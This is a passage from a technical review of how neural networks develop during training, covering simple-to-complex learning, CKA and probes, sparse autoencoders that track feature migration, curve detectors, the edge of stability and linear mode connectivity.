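Here x is an image, xᵢ is one of its pixel values, and Lᵢⱼ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to pixel values i and j. Terms of order n carry a factor of 1/n!, so the complex, high-order terms should start out small and become important later. This argument gives a reason to expect that order, and the evidence for it comes from experiments with two kinds of synthetic image.

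To make an image with little more than the right mean pixel values, the program draws each of the 3,072 values independently from those found at the same position in real images of the class. The result is coloured static. It matches the full distribution of values at each position, not just the mean, but has almost none of the relations between positions.

To match covariances as well, the program calculates the class mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, a table of 3,072 by 3,072 numbers, and draws

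x = μ + Az

where z is a list of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution and A is a matrix chosen so that AAᵀ = Σ. Of all the distributions with that mean and covariance, this one has the least additional structure. Some of its values lie outside the range a real pixel can take, so the team also made a version that stays within the range. To a person, none of these synthetic images looks like an aeroplane or a frog.

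The team trained several kinds of network on the real CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on the synthetic images throughout training. Accuracy on the static rose early, peaked and fell. Accuracy on the images with matching covariances peaked later and higher, then fell too. The loss fell at first and then rose. By the end of training, accuracy was often below the 10% expected from guessing. The size of the network made little difference.

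The fall doesn't prove that the networks stopped using means and covariances, since they may only have come to need something else that the synthetic images lack. A second experiment is more convincing because it used real photographs. The researchers edited images of one class to have the mean and covariance of another, changing them as little as possible. For classes P and Q, the edit is

T(x) = B(x − μ_P) + μ_Q

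where the matrix B turns the covariance of P into that of Q. An aeroplane edited towards "bird" still contains much of the complex structure of an aeroplane. Even so, one type of network gave the new class as its answer more than 40% of the time after 1,024 steps. At 128 images per step, this was in the third epoch of a run of about 168. Complex statistics took over later.

The pattern depends on the dataset. On MNIST, accuracy on synthetic images hardly fell, probably because means and covariances are enough to produce a recognisable digit. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, no network did better than chance on the static. Belrose and colleagues suggest that house numbers vary too much in colour and background for means to help.

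The rule that networks learn simple statistics first also doesn't settle the order in which they learn covariances. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) examines networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. The inputs came from the Ising model, a physics model of a magnet as a grid of spins that point up or down. The autoencoders learned the top 13 principal components, which are the directions in which the data vary most, mostly at the same time. One might have expected them to learn the components with the most variance first, so the result shows that a plausible simple-to-complex order can fail. It doesn't contradict the classifier results, which compare means with covariances and covariances with more complex statistics.

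### The same test on language models

In text, how often each token occurs corresponds to a mean, and how often two tokens occur together corresponds to a covariance. Belrose and colleagues proved that these token frequencies are equivalent to means and covariances once text is encoded as numbers. They generated nonsense text in which each token depended only on overall frequency, or only on the token before it, and measured the Pythia models' loss on it at successive checkpoints.

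At first, the curves looked like those of the image classifiers. Loss on the nonsense text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000. It then fell again, which had not happened with images, and in smaller models it rose once more late in training. The researchers think the second fall occurred because the models had learned to use the statistics of the earlier text in a passage to predict what follows. In the largest model, late checkpoints predicted better further into a passage and early ones did not, though the researchers call this evidence correlational. An image classifier processes each image separately, so it has no earlier text to use and could not show this kind of second fall.

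### The path of a run through its predictions

A researcher can treat all of a network's predictions as a single point instead of scoring them. A classifier gives ten probabilities for each of 50,000 training images, and since the ten must add up to 1, nine are free to vary. Each checkpoint is then a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions, and a training run is a path through it. Networks with completely different designs can be compared in this space because it depends only on their predictions.

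Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, compared paths from 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10. These covered six network designs and several training methods, with up to ten seeds. About 70 checkpoints from each gave 151,407 points. They measured the distance between networks u and v with the Bhattacharyya distance:

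d(u, v) = −(1/N) Σₙ ln Σ_c √(pᵤₙ(c) pᵥₙ(c))

Here N is the number of images and pᵤₙ(c) is the probability that network u gives to class c for image n. The distance between identical predictions is 0. A network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 is at a distance of −ln √0.1, or 1.15, from the correct answers, which is half its loss of 2.30.

The researchers then looked for a few dimensions that would preserve the distances between all these points. Three dimensions accounted for 76% of the "stress", a measure of how well the reduced picture keeps the distances, and fifty accounted for 98%. Stress is related to variance, but these figures are not percentages of variance explained. For predictions on test images, the first three dimensions accounted for 63% of the stress.

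A network's architecture affected its path through training the most, followed by the choice of optimiser. A ResNet with 43.9 million weights followed nearly the same path as one with 0.3 million, only faster. This is encouraging for using small networks to study larger ones, though the comparison covers only one family of networks trained on the same data. Networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the usual path when they were trained on the real ones.

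Mao and colleagues could recreate much of the three-dimensional picture from four points: complete uncertainty, the correct answers, and two averages of models near the beginning and end of training. The three dimensions do not mean that a network learns three things. The researchers suggest that paths look alike because networks fit the same easy images first and the same hard ones last, which agrees with the shared learning order. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) follows this up with linear models, which can be analysed exactly, and attributes the small number of dimensions to the task rather than to any lack of flexibility in the networks.

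### Essential dynamics and its false turns

*Essential dynamics* is a simpler way to draw such a path. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) traces the technique to a 1993 paper and notes its use in molecular biology. For an image classifier, a researcher could record the ten output scores for each of the same 1,000 images at 101 checkpoints, producing a table of 101 rows and 10,000 columns. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which the rows differ most, and the researcher plots the run along two or three of them.

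A sharp turn in the plot looks like the boundary between two developmental stages, and researchers have used such turns to help identify stages in small transformers. But a path that wanders at random also turns. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that for a long random walk in very many dimensions, component k at step t of n is proportional to

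cos(πkt/n)

and accounts for 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component therefore takes 61% and the second 15%. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, a plot of the second against the first is a smooth parabola that turns exactly halfway through the walk. Nothing happened at that moment.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein wrote about weights, but the mathematics applies to any record that changes like a random walk. Real training also has a direction. If a random walk drifts steadily, the first component captures the drift and the others curve as before. The researchers found that the variances for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet resembled those of a random walk with drift.

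*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a post about the transformer work, warns of this artefact and counts a turn as meaningful only if it appears at the same time and place in several projections. That check helps but can still miss a false turn, since the second and fourth components of a random walk both turn at the halfway point. A researcher could also repeat the analysis on the first half of the run. A false turn of this kind would move to the new halfway point, while a real change should stay at the same step.

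Mao and colleagues found that the predictions of different networks shared a few dimensions. The random-walk artefact doesn't explain this result, because a single random walk fits into a few dimensions but many independent walks would each need their own. The networks' weights roughly followed that pattern, as each new seed reduced the share of the variation that a few components could explain.

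### Same predictions, different mechanisms

If every photograph of a car in a dataset shows a road, one network may recognise cars by their wheels and another by the tarmac. Both could classify the same test images correctly, and could even learn them in the same order. A photograph of a car on grass would distinguish the two networks. The edited images of Belrose and colleagues also set two possible cues against each other in this way. Someone has to think of the right cue before such a test can be made.

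Sometimes no input can reveal how a network produces its answers. For example, there are 144 ways to add two hours on a clock face, and a network that has stored all 144 answers can give the same outputs as one that calculates them. Mao and colleagues similarly note of their own results that networks whose predictions follow a common path need not have similar weights, because different weights can produce the same function. Outputs also can't show when a structure begins to form if it doesn't affect the answers until later.

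## How are internal features followed through training?

A neuron keeps the same position in the network throughout training. Neuron 74 of a layer is still neuron 74 at the next checkpoint, so a researcher can plot how strongly it responds to an image (its *activation*) over the course of training. A feature, however, may move to another neuron or layer, split in two, or spread over many neurons, and the checkpoints don't record where it went.

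*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) followed individual neurons through training. It labelled each neuron by comparing the parts of images that activated it with regions that people had marked as road, car and so on. In an AlexNet that learned to classify scenes, neuron 74 detected roads early in training and cars later, while neuron 108 changed from roads to aeroplanes. The paper also retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, and only 139 of the 256 neurons in one layer kept their labels. One neuron changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls.

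### Comparing whole layers

Researchers can compare all of a layer's activations at once. They show the same images to two checkpoints and record the activations in two tables, X and Y, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. A similarity score then compares the tables without pairing up their columns.

SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis, 2017) first reduces each table to the directions that contain most of its variation. It then finds the combination of directions in X and the combination in Y that correlate most strongly across the images, then the next such pair, and so on. The similarity score is the average of these correlations.

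Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) needs no such reduction. After subtracting each column's average, the researcher calculates

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The matrix YᵀX measures how each neuron in one table varies with each neuron in the other. CKA ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for colour and one for shape, and a researcher tests it with four pictures. By the next checkpoint, training has rotated the activations by 45 degrees. Negative values mean below-average activation.

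| Picture | Neuron 1, before | Neuron 2, before | Neuron 1, after | Neuron 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Red box | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Blue ball | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Blue box | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Neuron 1 used to separate red from blue. Now it responds most to the red ball, least to the blue box, and by the same amount to the other two. Neuron 2 no longer separates balls from boxes. But CKA is exactly 1. XᵀX and YᵀY both have 4s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so each has a norm of √32. The four entries of YᵀX are each 2.83 or −2.83, and their squares add up to 32, so CKA is 32 / (√32 × √32).

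CKA does not change when a layer is rotated. For some purposes this is right, because the next layer can undo a rotation by adjusting its weights. Network Dissection tested this by randomly rotating a layer of AlexNet and retraining the layers above it. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation. But rotating a layer also reduced the number of distinct concepts its neurons detected by 80%, a change that CKA would not detect.

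CKA also gives more weight to features with large activations. If colour varies three times as much as shape in a layer's activations, its variance is nine times as large. Comparing a checkpoint that represents only colour with a later one that represents both gives a CKA score of 81 / (9 × √82), or 0.994. Learning to represent shape has therefore lowered the score by less than 0.01.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found this kind of imbalance in real convolutional networks trained to report several properties of an image at once, including its colour and shape. Even after the networks had learned all the properties, those without residual connections (shortcuts that carry activations past a layer) represented colour, the easiest property, much more strongly than the others, on average over 32 seeds. Shape was the slowest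 to learn, so CKA may be least sensitive to the features learned last.

### Probes for known properties

A *linear probe* tests for one property at a time. To find out when a network begins to represent wheels, a researcher labels photographs as having wheels or not, then trains a linear classifier to predict the label from a layer's activations, keeping the network's weights fixed. The researcher trains a new probe at every checkpoint, so a rotation of the activations between checkpoints does not reduce the probe's accuracy.

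Researchers also need to probe the untrained network, since a probe may be able to read a property such as colour from a network with random weights. Even a large improvement over that baseline doesn't show that the network uses the property. Barez and colleagues say researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. Probes also require someone to choose the property and label the images.

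In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) avoided the labelling by taking the properties from the network itself. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs and extracted 10,000 features from its next-to-last layer, about five times as many as the layer has neurons. They then tested how well linear probes could recover each feature from the same layer at earlier epochs.

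The team also scored each feature's complexity by how far through the network an image had to pass before a probe could read the feature. Simple features included sky, sea and lines, while complex ones included ears, whiskers and curves. More complex features tended to become readable later in training, but the correlation was just under 0.5, so complexity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in timing.

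The list of 10,000 features comes from the final epoch, so it can't include a feature that the network learned and later lost. Fel and colleagues partly made up for this by extracting new features at every epoch. The complexity of the average feature rose quickly and then levelled off, but the most important 1% became simpler over time, meaning that probes could read them from earlier and earlier layers. They compare this to sedimentation. They caution that the complexity score assumes each layer makes features as easy as possible for a linear probe to read, which is clearly false early in training. Some of the apparent simplification could therefore be an artefact.

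### Pictures of what each neuron responds to

*Feature visualisation* produces a picture of what activates a neuron. It starts with random pixels and repeatedly changes them to increase the neuron's activation. This is much like training, except that the pixels change and the weights stay fixed. Repeating the process at every checkpoint gives a series of pictures showing how the neuron changes during training.

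Kuntala, Ponce and colleagues (*Understanding Learning Dynamics of Neural Representations via Feature Visualization at Scale*, 2023) made feature visualization fast enough to produce more than a million pictures, which would be enough to show every unit in GoogLeNet at about 140 checkpoints. They studied a convolutional network trained without labels, using SimCLR. This method makes two altered copies of each photograph and trains the network to represent them similarly to each other and differently from other photographs.

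The team compared training with and without random colour changes to the copies of each image. With colour changes, the pictures for high-level features became steadily more diverse throughout training. Without them, low-level features were more diverse and high-level features developed less, probably because the network can easily match two copies with the same colours by colour alone, without learning as much about objects.

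However, each picture shows only what activates a neuron most, and the volunteers in Zimmermann and colleagues' study could predict a unit's responses to extreme images much better than its responses to milder ones. The method also follows neurons rather than features. If a wheel detector moves from one neuron to another, wheels will disappear from the first neuron's pictures and appear in the second's, and someone has to notice the connection.

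### Neurons or principal components

Neurons may be the wrong things to follow. *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2026), a conference poster, compares neurons with the principal components of a layer's activations. Chen and Bonner trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet, calculated the components of the finished networks, and measured how far each component had developed at every earlier epoch.

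The principal components with the most variance were almost fully developed after one epoch. Those with less variance developed gradually, and some did not settle until the last epochs. Individual neurons did not divide into early and late groups in this way. The order of the components fits earlier theory, including work by Imbue, an AI company, on a simplified linear model of self-supervised learning. That model learns the dominant directions first. Chen and Bonner conclude that principal components, not neurons, are the natural basis for understanding how visual features develop.

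The result is useful for timing, but the conclusion seems too strong. If every neuron is a similar mixture of early and late components, all neurons will appear to develop at about the same rate. Neurons would then be a poor way to measure timing, but that doesn't show that components are good features. A principal component need not correspond to anything as specific as a wheel, and a layer can't have more components than neurons, although Fel and colleagues extracted far more features than the layer has neurons. Researchers found fewer recognisable concepts after they rotated AlexNet, which is evidence that individual neurons have some special status, at least for human interpretation. However, that rotation was random, and a rotation onto the principal components might have preserved more of the concepts.

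A component taken from the finished network would also seem undeveloped at epoch 10 if the layer represented the same information in a different direction then. A linear probe could distinguish this from missing information.

### Sparse autoencoders at every checkpoint

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover features directly from the activations, without labels and without assuming that each feature has its own neuron. For a vector of activations x, it calculates

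z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one candidate feature, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from those strengths. Training the SAE makes x̂ close to x while forcing most entries of z to be zero. There are usually many more candidates than neurons.

But SAEs bring back the matching problem in a new form. An SAE trained on one checkpoint may not fit the activations of the next. Training a new SAE produces a new list of candidate features, and nothing links feature 881 in one list to feature 881 in the other. Even two SAEs trained on the same activations may split or merge features differently.

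Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) combined both approaches in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. To follow a feature that an SAE found in layer 8 at epoch 1, for example, they first apply the same SAE to another layer or epoch and test whether the feature still responds to the same images. A low score could mean that the feature is gone, or only that the network now represents it in another direction. In the two-neuron example, a 90-degree rotation would reduce the score for colour to zero, even though colour would be as easy to read as before.

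They therefore also train a separate SAE at the second location and look for the candidate whose responses best match the original feature's. This works after a rotation, but only if both SAEs have found the feature. The final score is the higher of the two:

r = max(ρ_fixed, maxⱼ ρⱼ)

Here ρ_fixed is the correlation for the SAE carried over from the first location, and ρⱼ is the correlation with candidate j in the new SAE. Both are rank correlations, which compare the order of the images from weakest to strongest response and ignore the size of the activations. With 50,000 test images, the best of hundreds of unrelated candidates would reach a correlation of only about 0.015 by chance. Candidates that respond to related images are a bigger concern, since a dog feature could match a fur feature fairly well. Several features can also share the same best match. *Features have life history.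 And we should care* (2026), a language-model study, prevents this by pairing features one to one.

Järve and colleagues calculated this score across layers and epochs and used it to define *migration*, a change in the layer where a feature is easiest to detect. For each feature, they ignored scores below half its best match elsewhere, then calculated an average layer for each epoch from the remaining layers. If a feature is equally detectable in layers 7 and 8 at first and in layers 5 and 6 at the end, its average falls from 7.5 to 5.5, so it has moved two layers towards the input. They count a move of more than one layer as migration. They call a feature stable if it moves less than half a layer and spends at least 70% of its active life within one layer of its main position.

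They exclude features that are too spread out to have a clear position. In a 12-layer model, a feature equally detectable in three layers is kept, but one equally detectable in four is excluded. The detection threshold varies by feature. If a feature's best match anywhere is only 0.2, a score just above 0.1 counts as a detection, so a poorly matched feature can still appear to have a history.

Järve and colleagues trained ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 12 layers, for 300 epochs on ImageNet and separately on Mixed 10, a set of about 77,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. It reached 72.55% accuracy on ImageNet and 86.37% on Mixed 10. At each layer they studied only the class token, a vector of 192 numbers that gathers information from the whole image for the final answer. Each SAE had 960 candidate features and used about 32 of them per image.

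Features moved mostly early in training and mostly towards the input. At most 4% moved deeper at any layer and epoch. Where movement was strongest, the average feature shifted about 2.5 layers towards the input. Features that the SAEs found at epoch 1 typically moved from around layers 3–5 to around layers 1–3. The deeper layers stabilized first and remained more stable than the early ones.

The movement towards the input agrees with what Fel and colleagues saw in their most important features. They used a different kind of network and a different method, so the agreement is some evidence that the pattern isn't an artefact of either. CKA can't show this movement in any detail. When Järve and colleagues compared CKA with their own scores, it followed the general trend, but individual features from the same layer and epoch had very different histories.

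Features also became more specific to single classes. Among the active features in one comparison, 70 of 825 (8%) were class-specific at epoch 1 and 461 of 1,406 (33%) at epoch 300. Ranadive and colleagues found what looks like the reverse in ResNet-50, where neurons in the earlier layers became less class-selective after the first epoch. Both results could be right, because the ResNet-50 result concerns single neurons in early layers, while the other concerns combinations of neurons in the class token, which supports the final classification. Järve and colleagues found no link between how specific a feature was and how it migrated.

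The researchers acknowledge several limits. They did not repeat the study with several seeds, and they stopped training the SAEs before full convergence. They covered only linearly readable features and ordinary training with labels. Rank correlation can be unreliable when a feature is zero on most images, as SAE features are. The comparison between the datasets doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Mixed 10 also has broader classes and a much smaller test set. The SAEs had only 960 candidate features for 1,000 ImageNet classes, so they could not have had a separate feature for every class even if the network did.

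The authors justify using a small network partly by citing earlier work that found similar representations in ViT-Tiny and the larger ViT-Base, as measured by CKA. This is weak support, since they also argue that two layers can have high CKA and contain different features. Whether features migrate the same way in a larger vision transformer remains to be tested.

For ImageNet, training the SAEs and comparing their features took about 192 hours on one Nvidia H200 GPU. At that rate, repeating the study with a hundred seeds would take more than two years on the same GPU, not counting the time to train the networks. SAEs are therefore poorly suited to experiments with hundreds of runs, unless researchers use smaller networks or choose a few layers and checkpoints in advance.

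### Curve detectors: an open experiment

Researchers can test directly for a feature they already understand, without using SAEs. Curve detectors are a good candidate. These neurons respond to a curve at a particular orientation, largely regardless of its colour or brightness, and respond less as the curve turns away from that orientation. Researchers have studied them most closely in GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), where a family of curve detectors covers most orientations.

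The network's first layer contains edge detectors, and the next few layers combine these into detectors for lines, tiny curves and then larger curves. A curve is roughly a chain of short edges, each at a slightly different angle from the last. A detector for an arch therefore has positive weights from neurons that detect a rising edge on the left, a flat edge at the top and a falling edge on the right. It has negative weights from neurons that detect edges at conflicting angles. Rotating this whole pattern of weights gives the detector for the next orientation.

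In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) understood the curve-detecting circuit well enough to design a set of curve detectors by hand. The hand-designed neurons responded to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations in roughly the same way as the learned ones. Few other circuits in image networks have been reconstructed this completely, so researchers know unusually well what to look for at earlier checkpoints.

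In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the early layers of the finished network and found additional curve features at orientations that no single neuron covered. The SAEs also split a neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations. Most of its activity went to two separate curve features, but a weaker double-curve feature remained, and it shrank when she made the SAE sparser. The number of curve detectors a researcher finds therefore depends partly on the search method.

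In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, Neel Nanda suggested training an Inception network with checkpoints to see whether the curve detectors form in a phase transition, in a loose sense. Nobody seems to have published an answer. Searches of preprints, PubMed and the web found only related results.

According to course notes from the Bau Lab, a university interpretability group, simple features such as edge detectors form gradually, while circuits composed of several parts form in sudden transitions. By this rule, a curve detector should form suddenly, because it is composed of edge detectors. However, the notes are a teaching summary rather than a measurement, and their example of a composed circuit is the induction head, which comes from language models.

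Other studies have measured related features during training. *IRIS* (2026) followed sensitivity to orientation in a large vision transformer and found that it matured very early in the first layers, while the deeper layers gradually lost it. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) tested whether networks treat a broken outline as similar to a complete one. This effect peaked before training finished in both a simple network and an Inception network, then fluctuated and weakened slightly. Curve detectors might also peak early, so researchers should keep measuring them after they appear.

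*Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions* (2026) follows the arrangement of all the filters in a layer instead of matching individual ones. Rotating an edge filter through a full circle returns it to its starting point, so filters at every orientation form a loop in the space of possible filters. In the second layer of small networks trained on handwritten digits, one loop was present at the start of training, and several more appeared together as accuracy began to rise. The method could show whether a whole family of filters forms at once, although the loops don't identify curve detectors.

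To answer Nanda's question, a researcher could show every neuron arcs of many orientations and sizes, with straight lines as a control, at closely spaced checkpoints. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* used a similar test on a trained network and found, with 362 drawn shapes, units that prefer particular boundary curves, much like neurons in area V4 of the visual cortex. Activations can grow during training for reasons unrelated to curves, so it would be best to measure each response against the neuron's usual range on ordinary photographs.

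A researcher could do many more training runs with a CIFAR-10 classifier than with Inception, but would first have to check that the classifier has clear curve detectors, because the images are so small. Each run would also need its own graph, because if the detectors form within 50 steps in every run but at a different time in each, an average over a hundred runs will show a slow, steady rise.

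## What do the weights and the shape of the loss show?

Researchers can test for curve detectors because they already know what one looks like. They can also record how large the weights are at every checkpoint, or how strongly the loss curves around them, without choosing a feature to look for. But these measurements are hard to interpret. A sudden change might mean that a circuit has formed, or only that gradient descent has begun to behave differently.

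### How much curvature gradient descent can tolerate

Suppose a network has a single weight, x, and its loss is L(x) = ½Sx². The loss is lowest at x = 0, and S is its curvature, or how fast the slope changes. The gradient is Sx, so one step of size η (the step size is also called the learning rate) gives

x_new = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

Each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηS. If that factor is between −1 and 1, the weight shrinks towards the minimum. If it is below −1, each step overshoots and lands further away on the other side. The limit is therefore 1 − ηS = −1, or

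S = 2/η

At a step size of 0.01, the limit on curvature is 200. With a curvature of 150, each step multiplies the weight's offset from the minimum by −0.5, and the weight soon settles. With a curvature of 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is more than 100 times as far from the minimum as when it started.

In a real network, the loss curves by different amounts in different directions. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature, and its largest eigenvalue is the *sharpness*. For a network with 274,000 weights, the Hessian has 75 billion entries, but a program can find the sharpness without writing them out. It picks a random direction, calculates how the gradient changes along it, uses that change as the next direction, and repeats until the direction stays the same.

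### Sharpness rises to the limit and stays there

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) found that the sharpness usually rises to 2/η during training, where η is the step size. Classical theory assumes that training works because the sharpness stays below this value. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all the images at every step instead of random batches. With a very small step size, the sharpness rose almost throughout training. With a step size of 0.01, it rose to 200, and the weights began to swing back and forth along the most curved direction. The loss spiked about 215 steps later, but then continued to fall unevenly while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200.

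The team then cut the step size partway through another run, which raised the limit from 200 to 300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit. They found the same behaviour in many kinds of network, including a transformer trained on text.

Avoiding this "edge of stability" would make training very slow. When the researchers trained a VGG, an older type of convolutional network, in steps so small that training was almost continuous, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the limit at that peak, gradient descent would need a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, it finished in 329 steps.

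It is easy to see when sharpness reaches the limit, but the timing depends on the step size. In the small network, runs with different step sizes followed the same path until each reached its own limit. A levelling-off in the sharpness curve therefore shows that the optimiser has reached its limit, and the network need not have learned anything in particular at that moment. Cohen and colleagues did not know why sharpness rises, or whether sharp solutions differ from flat ones in any important way.

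### Why training doesn't collapse

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024), a team that included three authors of the earlier paper explained how gradient descent survives. Suppose the weights swing around a central point w̄, along the most curved direction u, and are currently a distance x from the centre. The gradient there is approximately

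∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The first term is the ordinary gradient at the centre. The second produces the back-and-forth movement, and averages to zero because x is positive as often as negative. The third contains x², which is never negative, so its effect doesn't cancel out. ∇S is the direction in which sharpness increases fastest, and since gradient descent moves against the gradient, every swing pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. As the swings grow, this push grows with their square until the sharpness drops below the limit. The swings then die down and the sharpness rises again.

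Averaging over the swings gives a smooth path, which the researchers call a *central flow*:

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here σ² is the average squared size of the swings. It must be just large enough to stop the sharpness from rising past 2/η, so the researchers can calculate it without following each swing. They tested this on a small vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10. The sharpness reached 2/η at around step 2,900. A second direction reached it at around step 3,600, which required a more general version of the formula. The predicted path stayed close to the real one throughout.

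This explains the optimiser's behaviour, but not why sharpness rises. It covers only training on all the images at once. It is also less accurate at large step sizes, and errors are more common with the usual loss for classifiers than with squared error.

For developmental research, the theory is most useful as a warning about loss curves. Swings along one direction at the limit add about σ²/η to the average loss. If a researcher cuts the step size and the swings die down, the extra loss disappears and the curve drops suddenly, even if the network has learned nothing new. A spike in the loss can also be just a large swing.

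### Random batches and rescaled weights

Nearly everyone trains networks on random batches of images instead of the full set at every step. Sharpness then usually stays below 2/η and doesn't settle at a predictable value. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a related quantity does settle at 2/η. This quantity is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches. The ordinary sharpness is generally lower than this average, which helps explain the old observation that small batches lead to flatter solutions. Researchers comparing the sharpness of two runs therefore have to keep the batch size and step size the same.

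Research on the edge of stability continued in 2026. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) studies the gap between ordinary sharpness and the limit, and *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) studies language models. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) is more relevant to developmental interpretability because it connects the edge of stability to how a network learns different parts of its data.

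Sharpness has a further weakness, which is that it depends on how the network is parameterised. Consider a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. It has one training example, with input 1 and correct answer 1, so its squared error is (ab − 1)². Any pair of weights with ab = 1 is perfect, and all such pairs give the same output for every input. But the sharpness at these points is

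2(a² + b²)

With a = b = 1, the sharpness is 4. With a = 10 and b = 0.1, it is 200.02, just over the limit for a step size of 0.01. The two networks compute the same function, but the second is fifty times as sharp, so a rise in sharpness between two checkpoints doesn't prove that the function has changed. The Hessian's other eigenvalue is 0 at all these points, and the local learning coefficient is designed to handle such flat directions.

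### Copying a network partway through training

Sharpness describes the loss close to one set of weights, while a test called *linear mode connectivity* compares two sets that may be far apart. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used this test in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* to ask when the random order of the training data stops affecting where a run ends up.

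They trained a network for k steps and made two copies. Each copy then trained to the end with its own random data order and its own random alterations to the images. This gave two sets of final weights, w₁ and w₂, which the researchers blended in 30 different proportions:

w(α) = (1 − α)w₁ + αw₂

At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of its values in the two copies. The researchers measured the error of each blend. The *barrier* is the highest error along the line minus the average error of the two finished copies. If both copies get 8% of images wrong and the worst blend gets 60% wrong, the barrier is 52 percentage points. They treated a barrier below 2 points as no barrier, and averaged results over nine combinations of starting weights and data orders.

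All the networks except the smallest had a large barrier when they were copied before any training, and some blends did no better than guessing. The barrier shrank and then disappeared as the copies were made later in training.

| Network | Dataset | Copies have no barrier from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | step 0 | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
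| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures are for error on test images. On training images, ResNet-50 lost its barrier later, and Inception-v3 kept one at every copying point the team tried. Copies made later have less training time left in which to diverge, so the team repeated the experiment on the two CIFAR-10 networks, training every copy for a full-length run, and got indistinguishable results.

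The test gives a date, but a barrier is hard to interpret. If a wheel detector forms in neuron 12 of one copy and neuron 40 of the other, averaging the weights could ruin both detectors even though the copies work the same way. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) mentions a proof that networks without a linear connection must have dissimilar mechanisms, but that can only hold if differences in neuron order are ignored. The barrier might therefore disappear when the neurons' roles become fixed, rather than when the network's method does.

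Frankle and colleagues came closer to identifying structure in the network with a second experiment, on pruning. They trained a ResNet-20, removed the smallest weights until 16.8% were left, reset those to their original random values and trained the pruned network. It finished 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network. When they instead reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training, pruned networks could match the full network's accuracy, but only if there was also no loss barrier between copies of the pruned network. By that point in training, about a sixth of the weights seem to be enough for the rest of it, though the experiment doesn't show what those weights compute.

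### What else changes in the first few epochs

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) repeated the copying experiment and took other measurements at the same time. They called the original network the parent and the copies its children. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the barrier between children fell almost to zero if the parent had trained for two to five epochs before being copied. This agrees with the earlier result, since 2,000 steps of 128 images are about five epochs.

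They also tracked the *neural tangent kernel*, a table with an entry for each pair of images:

k(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ

J(x) gives how fast each output for image x changes as each weight changes. An entry in the table is large if a small training step on one image of a pair would strongly affect the outputs for the other. If a network represents fur, for example, a step on one photograph of a dog may change its outputs for other furry animals. The kernel thus indirectly shows which images the network treats as alike.

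The kernel changed quickly while the barrier was falling, then slowly and at a steady rate. To find out whether the early change was useful, the team stopped ordinary training at various points and continued with a simplified linear version of the network, whose kernel can't change. With the kernel from epoch 3 or 4, the error was at most a third of the error with the initial kernel. With a kernel from between epochs 30 and 90, depending on the experiment, the linear version did about as well as the network did after 200 epochs of ordinary training.

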